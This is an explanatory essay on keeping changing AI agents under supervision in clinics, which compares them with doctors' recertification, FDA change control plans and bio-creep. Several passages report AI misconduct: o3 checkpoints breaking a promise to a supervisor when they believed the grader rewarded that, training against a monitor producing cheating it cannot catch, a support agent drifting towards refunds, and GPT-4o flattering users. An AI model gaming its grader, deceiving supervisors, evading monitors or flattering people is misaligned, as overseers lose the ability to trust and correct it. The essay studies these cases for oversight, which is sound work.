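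It can also be hard to predict where training will lead. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained 60 copies of one small model on the same questions in the same order, and let each copy choose its own scores. The copies developed different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one praised its own essays. The scoring rule left almost everything open, so these differences came from chance. Zhong calls it a toy project, and no sensible company would let a model score itself without criteria.

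### How a habit spreads during training

When the score is well defined, training is more predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics, treating a model's habits as variants that compete. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that show some habit. Its log-odds are

*L* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

and training changes them according to how much better the habit scores than the alternatives. If that advantage stays constant, *L* rises by about the same amount with each batch of training.

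When *L* rises steadily, the frequency of a habit rises unevenly. Suppose a habit starts out in 1% of attempts and takes 100 batches to reach 50%. An examiner would find it in only 9% of attempts after 50 batches but in 91% after 150, although nothing about the training had changed in between.

Beam's developer fitted its equations to a single training run, then predicted the results of other runs from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains in score had a correlation of 0.79. The equations also predicted whether one kind of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different scoring rules.

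As an AI system learns, a trait can become more common without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average in a population changes based on the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulation, traits that merely tended to accompany high-scoring actions became more common, and those that accompanied low-scoring actions became rarer. If a clinic's agent were rewarded only for accuracy, and its accurate replies happened to be blunter than its inaccurate ones, it could become blunter.

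A model could score highly in almost any setting by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, a habit researchers call reward-seeking. This is difficult to detect because a model aiming to please the grader behaves the same as one aiming to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

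The team separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, though they couldn't finish the task without it.

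| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version could be honest or dishonest, depending on what it predicted would score well. A supervisor who saw only the 9% figure would have thought it was honest.

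These checkpoints had no safety training, and the conflict in the invented documents might seldom arise in normal use, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every round of training makes a model more likely to favor what its grader rewards.

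The variety of training tasks may help explain such differences. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more diverse, because guessing what the grader wants works across tasks, unlike a trick specific to one task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. Most of this training happens before release, but it matters afterwards because live training like Cursor's continues the process, and because a newer model that a provider swaps in may have had more of it.

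### Do clinicians change in the same way?

It may seem that doctors improve gradually and keep their character, whereas an AI agent can change fundamentally overnight. The trainee who learned to examine bladders did improve steadily over several hundred procedures, and her supervisors could presumably have watched it happen.

But speed alone is a poor way to tell clinicians and AI agents apart, because clinicians can also change abruptly. A stroke can suddenly end a surgeon's career. Burnout or depression can change several dispositions at once, making a careful doctor slow, irritable and less willing to admit a mistake. New technology can make an expert a beginner again. The surgeon in the spinal study already had an established technique, but he still had to be charted as a learner when he took up the endoscopic one. And some AI agents change gradually, as the self-training models did.

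The number of copies is a more important difference. If 100 hospitals each have their own doctor for some task, and each doctor has a 2% chance of a sudden decline in a given year, about two hospitals a year will have a problem. If all 100 instead use the same AI agent, which has a 2% chance of a bad update in a given year, all 100 will have a problem at once in about one year out of 50. The average number of affected hospitals per year is the same, but in the bad year there is no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

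Declining performance is also harder to detect in an AI agent than in a doctor. Colleagues notice a failing doctor partly because they can compare her with doctors who haven't changed. If every copy of an agent changes at once, the clinic has nothing to compare it with unless someone has kept the old version running. On the other hand, one repair can fix every copy of an agent, while no single treatment can fix burnout in every doctor.

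This contrast holds for weights, but less well for agents that learn through memory, because each copy has its own history. The customer service agent that discovered refunds at round 60 would not have affected a copy in another shop. Such agents are more like doctors, who pick up habits from the patients and colleagues they meet, so a hospital can't assume that its copy still resembles another hospital's. Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would make the copies' weights diverge.

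### What a hospital can see

| What changes | What the hospital can see for itself | What it depends on the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Saved skills and memory | The text, if it can open the files | Access, if the provider stores them |
| Instructions, tools and workflow | Its own edits | Edits the vendor makes on its own servers |
| The model's weights | Different answers to the same stored cases | The fact and date of the change, and what the training rewarded |
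| The reason for good behaviour | Very little while the grader rewards what the hospital wants | Comparisons of checkpoints from training |

Skills are the easiest change to inspect, since they are usually plain text files, but a reader can still miss the danger. Mao and colleagues had AI judges rate how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, from 1 to 5, and most methods scored close to 4. On OpenClaw, an automatic checker that reviewed each skill when the agent wrote it and again when it was reused still cut harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of useful work completed from 53% to 41%. A gentler version that tested repaired skills before accepting them kept harm to 5.3% and useful work at 52%.

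Weights are much harder to check because a customer can't read a change in them. The clinic can rerun stored cases and compare the answers, which will expose a large change, but detecting a small one takes more data than most customers have. If Composer's users kept 80% of its edits to begin with, a customer would need more than 7,000 edits from each version to detect the 2.28% improvement reliably, and the version might last five hours. Cursor has enough traffic to do this, but its customers generally don't. Cursor also saw the drift towards clarifying questions on a chart, while an individual programmer would have noticed, at most, that the tool was asking more questions.

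Outside evaluators also need some facts about training to interpret their results. A developer can use an automated monitor to detect and penalise reward hacking during training. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch, so a monitor that was useful early in training may no longer detect cheating by the end. A hospital that sees a falling rate of flagged misconduct therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model against the same monitor. If so, the fall is much weaker evidence of better conduct.

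A change in motive is the hardest to see. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) advise looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. That requires checkpoints saved during training, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Apollo's researchers could study o3's checkpoints because OpenAI took part in the work. vigji could test Olmo 3 without permission because the model's developers had published the versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

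## When a changed system must be certified again

Once a hospital knows that its agent has changed, it has to decide whether the old permission still holds. Medicine has two rules for doctors whose skills may have changed since their last check. A permission can lapse if the doctor has stopped doing the task, or after a set number of years.

### Lapsed practice and periodic renewal

The expiry period in an EPA description varies with the task. Ten Cate and Taylor expect some tasks to need practice every week or month, while others can go a few years without it. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can stop doing the task or return to supervision until trust is re-established. The training programme that set the date can't enforce it once she has graduated, so a hospital or regulator has to.

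There is better evidence that skills fade than there is about how fast. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a survey in which directors of surgical programmes perceived a marked decline in the skills of residents who had spent one to three years on research. The survey recorded only the directors' impressions, and they may have expected returning residents to be rusty. Ten Cate and Taylor also cite studies showing that people forget most biomedical knowledge within a few years if they don't rehearse it. A committee can't determine from either finding how long an obstetrician can go without performing a forceps delivery, so the expiry date for a particular task is still largely a matter of judgement.

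Skill can also decline during years of routine practice, according to other research. An expiry rule based on time away from practice misses this decline because the doctor never stops working. Periodic renewal can catch it, which is one reason licences, hospital privileges and many specialist certificates run for a limited time.

American specialists have long argued about whether renewing a board certificate improves care enough to justify the fees and the time. The study described earlier, which linked doctors' examination scores to their patients' deaths, suggests that an examination can measure something that matters. But those doctors were newly trained, so the result doesn't show that another examination at 50 would make a doctor's patients safer.

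Regular reviews of an AI agent can catch changes that nobody recorded, but a yearly review would come months too late if the provider replaced the model soon after the last one. Regulators of medical software therefore also treat a change as a reason for a new check.

### The FDA's change control plans

American device law was designed for products that stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker that later changes the device significantly generally has to apply again. This process works better for devices like artificial hips than for software that makers want to retrain every few months.

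The FDA handles planned changes through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A company describes the changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain. The current version, from August 2025, also covers when a change still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan will probably have to apply again before it releases the change.

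One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs suggest she is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. The maker's plan for doing this has three parts.

1. *Description of modifications.* The maker states the change and the result it expects, which here is significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the monitor detects) no more than a set margin below the original's. It also states how often it expects to update the monitor, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same one. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.
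2. *Modification protocol.* The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It keeps the test data away from the training process and sets the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. It may test again only if the failure turns out to have a cause unrelated to the plan.
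3. *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without asking again, provided it documents the change.

Companies have used this approach. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. Its developers also checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

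The FDA's other hypothetical cases show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
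| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a particular group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding tube checker | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

Some of the changes in the last column are improvements. The monitor's ability to predict instability is an unplanned benefit of retraining, and the feeding tube software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. Both changes need a new submission because the plan contained no agreed way to test the new function. Similarly, a hospital would require a resident cleared for routine births to get separate clearance for caesareans, even if she turned out to have a talent for them.

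Each of these devices has one narrow function, and an agent fits the scheme less easily. The FDA is willing to consider updates that software installs automatically, and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. It also allows for updates that differ from one hospital to another. An agent's memory changes both automatically and differently at each hospital. A maker could describe in advance that its agent will store patients' preferred names, and could test that. It could hardly set a pass mark for "the agent will learn whatever nurses' corrections teach it". *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also warns that a plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

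RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025, which the research it covers called a "missed opportunity". The United States had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, but makers generally lock them after authorisation. Regulators therefore have much less experience with medical AI that keeps changing than with medical AI that doesn't.

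### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider defined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial.

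The Act doesn't specify how detailed that advance definition must be, so a provider might write "periodic retraining on new patient data" and argue that this covers almost any change. The Act's term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's law on medical devices, so a provider may have to classify the same update twice, under different tests. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed a delay.

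Both systems depend on someone judging whether a change is significant, which is hard to do from a description of it. The British *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that retraining a system, or connecting it to other software differently, can affect its clinical outputs in ways that aren't immediately apparent, even though its intended purpose stays the same.

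### Bio-creep

A system can get much worse over a series of updates even if the company tests each one honestly. Statisticians first noticed this problem in drug trials, where a company often has to show only that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the last one approved, small losses can add up to a large one, an effect known as bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same could happen to medical AI, where updates are much quicker and cheaper than new drugs.

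They call an update acceptable if it is not worse than the reference version by more than a margin *ε* on any measure, and is better on at least one. If *m* is a version's score on a measure, the new version must satisfy

*m*(new) ≥ *m*(old) − *ε* on every measure, and *m*(new) > *m*(old) on at least one

This seems reasonable, since few updates improve everything. Suppose the agent that answers patients' messages hands over 90% of the messages that need a nurse and correctly answers 90% of the rest. The margin is 5 percentage points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

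| Version | Messages needing a nurse that it hands over | Other messages that it answers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Update 3 | 86.25% | 90% |
| Update 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Update 8 | 85% | 85% |
| Update 16 | 80% | 80% |

Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after 16 updates the agent misses twice as many messages that need a nurse as it did at the start. If the clinic had compared each update with the original version, it would have rejected the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

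Comparing each version with the original can still miss a decline. Suppose a good update had first raised both figures to 95%, and the agent had then declined in the same alternating way to about 91%. Every version would still look better than the original and acceptable compared with its predecessor, so the clinic would have lost most of the improvement without any version failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing with both the original and the latest version, but this could miss the decline too, depending on the pass marks.

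Harmful updates can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes a harmful update 5% of the time, and a company proposes 20 harmful updates, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An honest company may propose harmful updates because it is trying to make the product cheaper or simpler, or because its engineers repeatedly fit the model too closely to the training data.

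### What the simulations found

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared several approval policies in simulations, each run 50 times. In the first simulation, the proposed updates gradually deteriorated in the alternating pattern above. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the developer kept retraining a simple model on a growing set of data, so the updates tended to improve. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

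| Policy | Gradual deterioration | Ups and downs | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

Each of the two simple comparisons failed in one of these settings. The policy of comparing only with the latest version approved about nine updates during the gradual deterioration, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing only with the original worked there but did badly in the simulation with ups and downs. The original was weak in that simulation, so almost any update could beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates, both good and bad.

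The strictest policy worked in all three. It required a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limited errors from repeated testing by setting a budget for mistakes, which in these simulations allowed an average of no more than 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds. Each test used part of the budget, and the policy restored that part once the test was old enough. Without this, the budget would eventually run out and the policy would approve almost nothing, however good.

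In the growing data simulation, all the updating policies ended at about 95% sensitivity, but the strict one took longer to get there. Its sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period, compared with 92.2% for a policy that approved every update. In real use, patients would have missed much of the improvement while the tests were running.

The strict policy also failed when the patients changed. In another simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times because conditions kept shifting. The strict policy approved some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, noting that the earlier error limits hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is rarely true of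 a hospital over several years.

The simulations judged systems only on accuracy and did not measure effects on patients' health. Feng, Emerson and Simon still conclude from them that regulators may not want a fully automatic policy. Human experts could examine the system thoroughly every couple of years, and the company could use automatic tests to release updates in between. This would resemble the periodic renewal of a specialist's certification, with a check on each change as well.

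### A graded rule for agents

An agent with a memory changes whenever it writes a note, so a clinic that restarted supervision after every change would soon be restarting it daily. Xu and colleagues want any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or set of rules to create a new version, and want developers to identify what depends on it before release. That is a good rule for keeping records, but it doesn't determine how much new evidence each version needs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang would let minor updates take a faster route to a renewed autonomy certificate, but they don't specify which updates count as minor.

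The size of a change in the software is a poor guide, since one added sentence in an agent's instructions can matter more than a month of retraining. It is better to ask what the change could do, and whether stored cases would reveal it:

| What the change could do | What the clinic requires |
|---|---|
| Affect one patient's replies, without changing their medical content | A dated record |
| Alter replies within the certified task, in ways that stored cases would reveal | A test on stored cases before release, then a short period of same-day review |
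| Add a new kind of action or patient, or alter conduct in ways that stored cases could miss | A restart of supervision |

If it's unclear which row applies, the clinic uses the stricter one. A version that fails its stored-case test doesn't go live. The clinic compares each new version with every version it has approved, so bio-creep can't build up unnoticed.

If the vendor sees the same 1,000 stored messages before every update, its engineers can tune the agent to them, deliberately or not. The clinic therefore keeps part of the set hidden and regularly adds recent messages. The set should also include urgent symptoms and requests that the agent ought to refuse, because an update can damage how the agent handles these without affecting its ordinary replies.

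Suppose the message-answering agent notes in its memory that a patient likes to be called by her middle name. That change needs only a record. Then a doctor tells the agent that a potassium result of 5.3 is nothing to worry about in a particular man, and the agent notes that such results are harmless in anyone taking his blood pressure tablet. This second note is a new clinical rule, and possibly a dangerous one, even though the agent saved it the same way it saved the middle name.

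The clinic can let the agent use personal notes immediately but hold general ones in a queue and test them in a weekly batch before the agent uses them. Testing them afterwards could be too late. A single well-rated refund changed the customer service agent's conduct within ten rounds. The test also has to include enough relevant cases. If only 12 of the 1,000 stored messages concern potassium, the clinic would have to add more.

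A thousand personal notes may also give the agent a tone or habit that no single note explains. Running the whole test set every month with the agent's current memory loaded would catch at least the larger shifts.

**A new tool.** The clinic connects the agent to pharmacy records so that it can see which medicines a patient has collected. The task is the same, but the agent has more information, so the change calls for a stored-case test. The old messages have no pharmacy records attached, so the clinic has to add the records as they stood on the day of each message. Otherwise the test would show only how the agent behaves when its new tool finds nothing.

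A tool that books appointments is different because it adds an action. Booking needs its own description and starts under close supervision. The agent can keep its permission to answer messages if it passes the stored-case test with the booking tool connected. This test is needed because an agent that can book appointments may start offering them to patients instead of answering their questions.

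When a vendor retrains a model, the FDA's plan is the best guide. If the vendor described the retraining in advance and kept the same task, kind of data and scoring rule, a stored-case test and a period of same-day review should normally be enough. If the vendor has changed what the training rewards, or won't disclose what it rewards, supervision restarts. Cursor's coding model drifted towards asking needless questions because of its scoring rule, and a clinic that knew only that the model had "new data" would not have known to look for that drift.

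When a clinic replaces the model, supervision restarts, even if the new model scores higher on every published test, because the clinic can't assume it is as cautious as the old one. The clinic can still use its existing description of the task, list of risks and stored cases to find the obvious faults on the first day. Xu and colleagues recommend a silent phase before any live use, during which the old model can keep answering patients.

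Urgent repairs need an exception. If the vendor discovers that the agent can reveal one patient's results to another, the clinic should install the fix immediately, have nurses approve every reply, and run the tests afterwards.

### Would an agent that changes often ever leave supervision?

The obvious objection is that a product that improves every few weeks would never finish its supervised cases. To see when that is true, suppose the clinic requires *n* reviewed cases after a restart, the agent handles *v* cases a day, and restarts come every *T* days. The share of its time that the agent spends under supervision is

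*n* / (*vT*)

and if this is 1 or more, the agent never gets out. For a clinic that requires 1,250 reviewed replies, the results are:

| Replies per day | Restart every 90 days | Restart once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 2% |
| 50 | 28% | 7% |
| 10 | Always supervised | 34% |

The objection therefore holds for a small clinic whose provider replaces the model every quarter, but not for a busy one. It also holds for anything that changes as fast as Cursor's coding model. With a new version every five hours, and the supervised cases starting over each time, an agent would have to send 250 replies an hour to complete them before the next version.

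Small clinics that use the same version can pool their cases. Ten clinics that each send 10 replies a day would reach 1,250 in less than two weeks. The pooled cases show how well the shared model works. But each clinic's agent has its own memory and patients, so every clinic would still need to test its agent on its own stored cases and review a smaller sample of live replies.

The vendor can also release updates less often than it makes them, for example by retraining the model every day but sending customers a new version at most twice a year. The certified version can keep working in the meantime, because the permission belongs to that version. This only works if the vendor keeps the old version available, so a hospital should settle that before it signs the contract. If the vendor can withdraw a model at a month's notice, it also controls when the hospital has to restart supervision.

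Some vendors will refuse to update their products less often, and those products will stay under supervision indefinitely, as would a resident who changed specialty every month. This is the right result, because nobody will have had time to find out whether the current version is safe on its own.

The stronger version of the objection is that patients have to wait for a better system. If the new version would catch urgent messages that the old one misses, each week of testing may do some harm, as it did in the simulation where the strict policy lagged behind. The clinic can get part of the benefit early by having the new version read the same messages and alert a nurse to any that seem urgent, while the old version keeps writing the replies. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the nurse's time, but a correct alert gets a patient with chest pain a call that the certified version would not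 have prompted.

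## Watching performance and withdrawing permission

Recertification deals with known changes. A doctor's work can also get worse for no recorded reason, so a hospital has to keep watching her after clearing her, and it needs a way to stop her.

### Routine and focused reviews

American hospitals monitor every doctor who holds privileges through ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE). Each department chooses what data to collect, and the medical staff approves the choice. Under Joint Commission standards (2023), the hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a doctor's privileges. The Joint Commission renumbered the standards in January 2026, but its *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar for hospitals, confirms that the expectations are the same.

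Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is a closer review of one doctor's work for a limited period. A hospital must do one whenever it grants a new privilege, and may do another if somebody questions whether the doctor's care is safe. Vargas (2026), in *Joint Commission Update 2026*, explains that no doctor is exempt because of board certification, experience or reputation. An eminent surgeon who changes hospitals therefore starts with a focused review, like a newly qualified one.

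Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals have two main ways to examine a concern about a doctor, according to GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. If leaders think the doctor can correct the problem without risk to patients, they begin an FPPE "for cause" and set the expected improvement and end date in advance. If the concern is more serious, outside doctors, usually three from her specialty, review the records of patients she has already treated. The hospital may then return her to ordinary monitoring, investigate further, or limit or revoke her privileges.

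Many hospitals do the routine part badly. Five of the ten most common faults that accreditation inspectors recorded against medical staffs in 2025 concerned OPPE or FPPE. Vargas describes hospitals that had no OPPE data on a doctor when they renewed her privileges, and others that relied on her department chief's opinion. Some used the same few measures for everybody, such as length of stay and completed records, which are a poor guide to the work of an anaesthetist or a psychiatrist. A clinic would make the same mistake if it monitored its message-answering agent by response time and patient satisfaction, because the monitoring charts described earlier can flag problems only in what is measured.

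A doctor who rarely works at a hospital produces too little data for the hospital to judge her performance. The hospital may then add data from another hospital where she holds the same privileges, but it must still collect its own.

### When a trainee falls behind

A supervisor who is worried about a resident can watch her more closely the next day without asking anyone. If the problem continues, the programme takes over. In *Defining Uniform Processes for Remediation, Probation and Termination in Residency Training*, Smith, Lypson and colleagues (2016) set out four stages for handling such problems and checked them in interviews with 12 programme directors and other training officials.

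| Stage | When it begins | Do later employers hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal remediation | Early signs of a problem | No |
| Formal remediation | Informal help has failed, or the problem is substantial | Usually not, if she recovers |
| Probation | Formal remediation has failed, or the problem is serious enough to skip it | Yes |
| Termination | She fails probation, or the problem is grave | Yes |

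From the second stage on, she gets a written plan that states the expected results, the reassessment date and the consequences of failing. Probation may also restrict her clinical work. Programmes name these stages differently. Rutgers Health (2026), for example, calls remediation a "period of concern" and treats only probation as disciplinary.

Remediation is common. Silverberg, Weizberg and colleagues (2015) surveyed 126 American programmes for *What is the Prevalence and Success of Remediation of Emergency Medicine Residents?* The programmes had put 351 of their 4,711 residents on remediation within three years, or 7.5%, although the paper gives the figure as 4.4%. *Dutch dismissal practices* cites widely varying estimates of how many residents struggle at least temporarily: 4–7% in internal medicine, 18–21% in surgery and related fields, and 9–23% in general practice.

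In the emergency medicine survey, 60% of remediation cases had succeeded, 9% had failed and 31% were still in progress, so about 87% of finished cases were successes. The average remediation lasted eight months. Among finished cases, 11% of residents with gaps in medical knowledge failed, compared with 20% of those with professionalism problems. The failure rate was 36% for "practice-based learning", roughly the ability to examine and improve one's own work, but only 22 residents were in that group. Many residents had several problems at once, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any one problem, but they fit the common view among teachers that knowledge is easier to correct than conduct.

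The success rate of remediation also depends on how a programme defines success. *Strategies for remediating clinical reasoning skill deficits in underperforming residents*, a 2026 review, found that between 55% and 100% of residents completed remediation and finished training in good standing. In one programme it covers, 51 of 53 learners passed a reassessment soon after coaching, but only 38 went on to graduate or continue in good standing.

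Dismissal is rare. ACGME's *Data Resource Book, Academic Year 2024-2025* (2025) reports 322 dismissals in the year to June 2024, about 0.2% of the 162,644 residents and fellows that year (ACGME, 2024). *Decline in attrition rates in United States pediatric residency and fellowship programs* found nearly the same rate, 1.87 per 1,000, among paediatric trainees between 2007 and 2020. Another 938 trainees withdrew in 2023–24, and some may have left because they expected dismissal. Probation is presumably less common than remediation and more common than dismissal, but programmes define it so differently that a national rate would mean little.

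Directors who dismiss a trainee have usually tried remediation first. *Unprofessional behaviour of GP residents leading to a dismissal dispute* studied 24 Dutch trainees in general practice who challenged their dismissal between 2011 and 2020, and 83% of them had already had some remediation. For an AI agent, an engineer's repair would replace those months of coaching and might take an afternoon. The agent would still need to be observed for much longer than that afterwards, for the same reason that the retest was a poor guide to the residents' later progress.

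### Suspension, hearings and reports

If patients wouldn't be safe during remediation, a hospital can immediately suspend some or all of a doctor's privileges and investigate afterwards, which is called summary suspension. VA policy requires it when letting the doctor continue could put patients in imminent danger.

The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a fair hearing and an appeal process for decisions to reduce, suspend or revoke a doctor's privileges. According to a 2018 conference handout from HCCA, an association for health care compliance staff, a doctor may request a hearing once a summary suspension has lasted more than 14 days.

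A hospital controls only what she does there. To stop her from practising elsewhere in the state, the medical board has to act on her licence, which it can restrict, suspend or revoke. Other hospitals may learn of the problem from the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database that they must check when they grant or renew privileges. According to the NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital must report any professional review action that restricts a doctor's or dentist's privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report any doctor or dentist who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for not being investigated.

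NPDB's *Q&A* says that a hospital must report a doctor whose suspension lasts more than 30 days, even if she asks for educational leave the day after she is suspended. Hooper Lundy's *HHS Releases Revisions to National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook* explains that a hospital must also file a report if a doctor needs a proctor, a colleague who oversees her work, for more than 30 days before she can use her privileges freely. If a hospital reports a suspension that turns out to last 30 days or less, it must void the report.

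The 30-day threshold gives both sides a reason to settle early. Podcast notes from Van Wey Law describe 29-day suspensions and quiet departures that avoid a report. The notes are a law firm's promotional material, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the incentive is clear from the rule itself.

### How well withdrawal works

Many hospitals have never reported a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). *Two-thirds of Texas hospitals have never reported problematic physicians*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a television station's search of NPDB records going back to 1990. Only 238 of 662 Texas hospitals had ever reported an action against a doctor's privileges. Nationally, about half had. Some of the hospitals that never reported are probably small and have had nobody to report. Singh's *National Practitioner Data Bank* found that a hospital's size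 and location help explain how much it reports. But it is hard to believe that about half of American hospitals have had no reportable case in decades.

State boards often don't act on the reports available to them. Public Citizen (2011) found 10,672 doctors in the data bank whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their privileges. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them (55%), who kept their licences without any formal restriction even though a hospital had judged them unfit for some or all of their work there. The analysis is old, and a board may have good reasons to disagree with a hospital.

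The best recent evidence about delay comes from the VA audit. GAO examined the files of 104 clinicians at five facilities, which it did not choose to be representative:

| Step | Expected time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary suspension | 30 days | 25 of 36 lasted longer; 3 had no clear dates |
| Outside review after a suspension | 30 days | 2 of 23 finished in time |
| Report to a state board | 100 days | 18 of 28 took longer, from 104 to 763 days |

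For seven more clinicians, the facilities never began the process of deciding whether to report them. One facility let a suspended clinician keep treating patients. Another suspended a clinician using a type of suspension meant for matters such as sick leave, and didn't consider a report to the data bank when the clinician resigned during the investigation. None of the five facilities could produce a complete and accurate list of the people it had reviewed or reported.

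Facility staff blamed limited training, staff turnover and wrong advice from regional offices. They also had trouble finding outside reviewers, because the work takes time away from patients and doesn't count toward a reviewer's productivity target. A suspension also leaves the doctor's patients waiting. Some residency directors hesitate because they fear lawsuits and retribution. Silverberg and colleagues cite an older survey in which 20% of internal medicine directors gave this as a reason for not labelling a resident as on remediation.

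As a result, a doctor can take the same problem from one hospital to the next. The Texas neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch, the subject of the law firm's podcast, kept finding new hospitals despite catastrophic results. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* advises boards to consider revoking a licence after repeated lesser offences, especially when earlier attempts at correction have failed. To do that, a board must keep records of complaints that led to no action, because each may look trivial alone.

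### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update in less than a week because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. This is the best-documented withdrawal of an AI model in recent years, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
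| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use and complaints; on Sunday night they change the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its account of what went wrong |

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, and later called that the wrong decision.

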